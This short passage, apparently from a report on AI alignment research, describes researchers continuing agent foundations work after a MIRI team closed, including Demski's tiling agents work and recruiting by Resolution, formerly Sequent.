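Some researchers have continued without MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported having no job or funding a little over a month after the team closed, but went on to publish the work on tiling agents described earlier. Resolution, an organisation formerly called Sequent, has also recruited for agent foundations research, according to *Richard Ngo's Shortform*.
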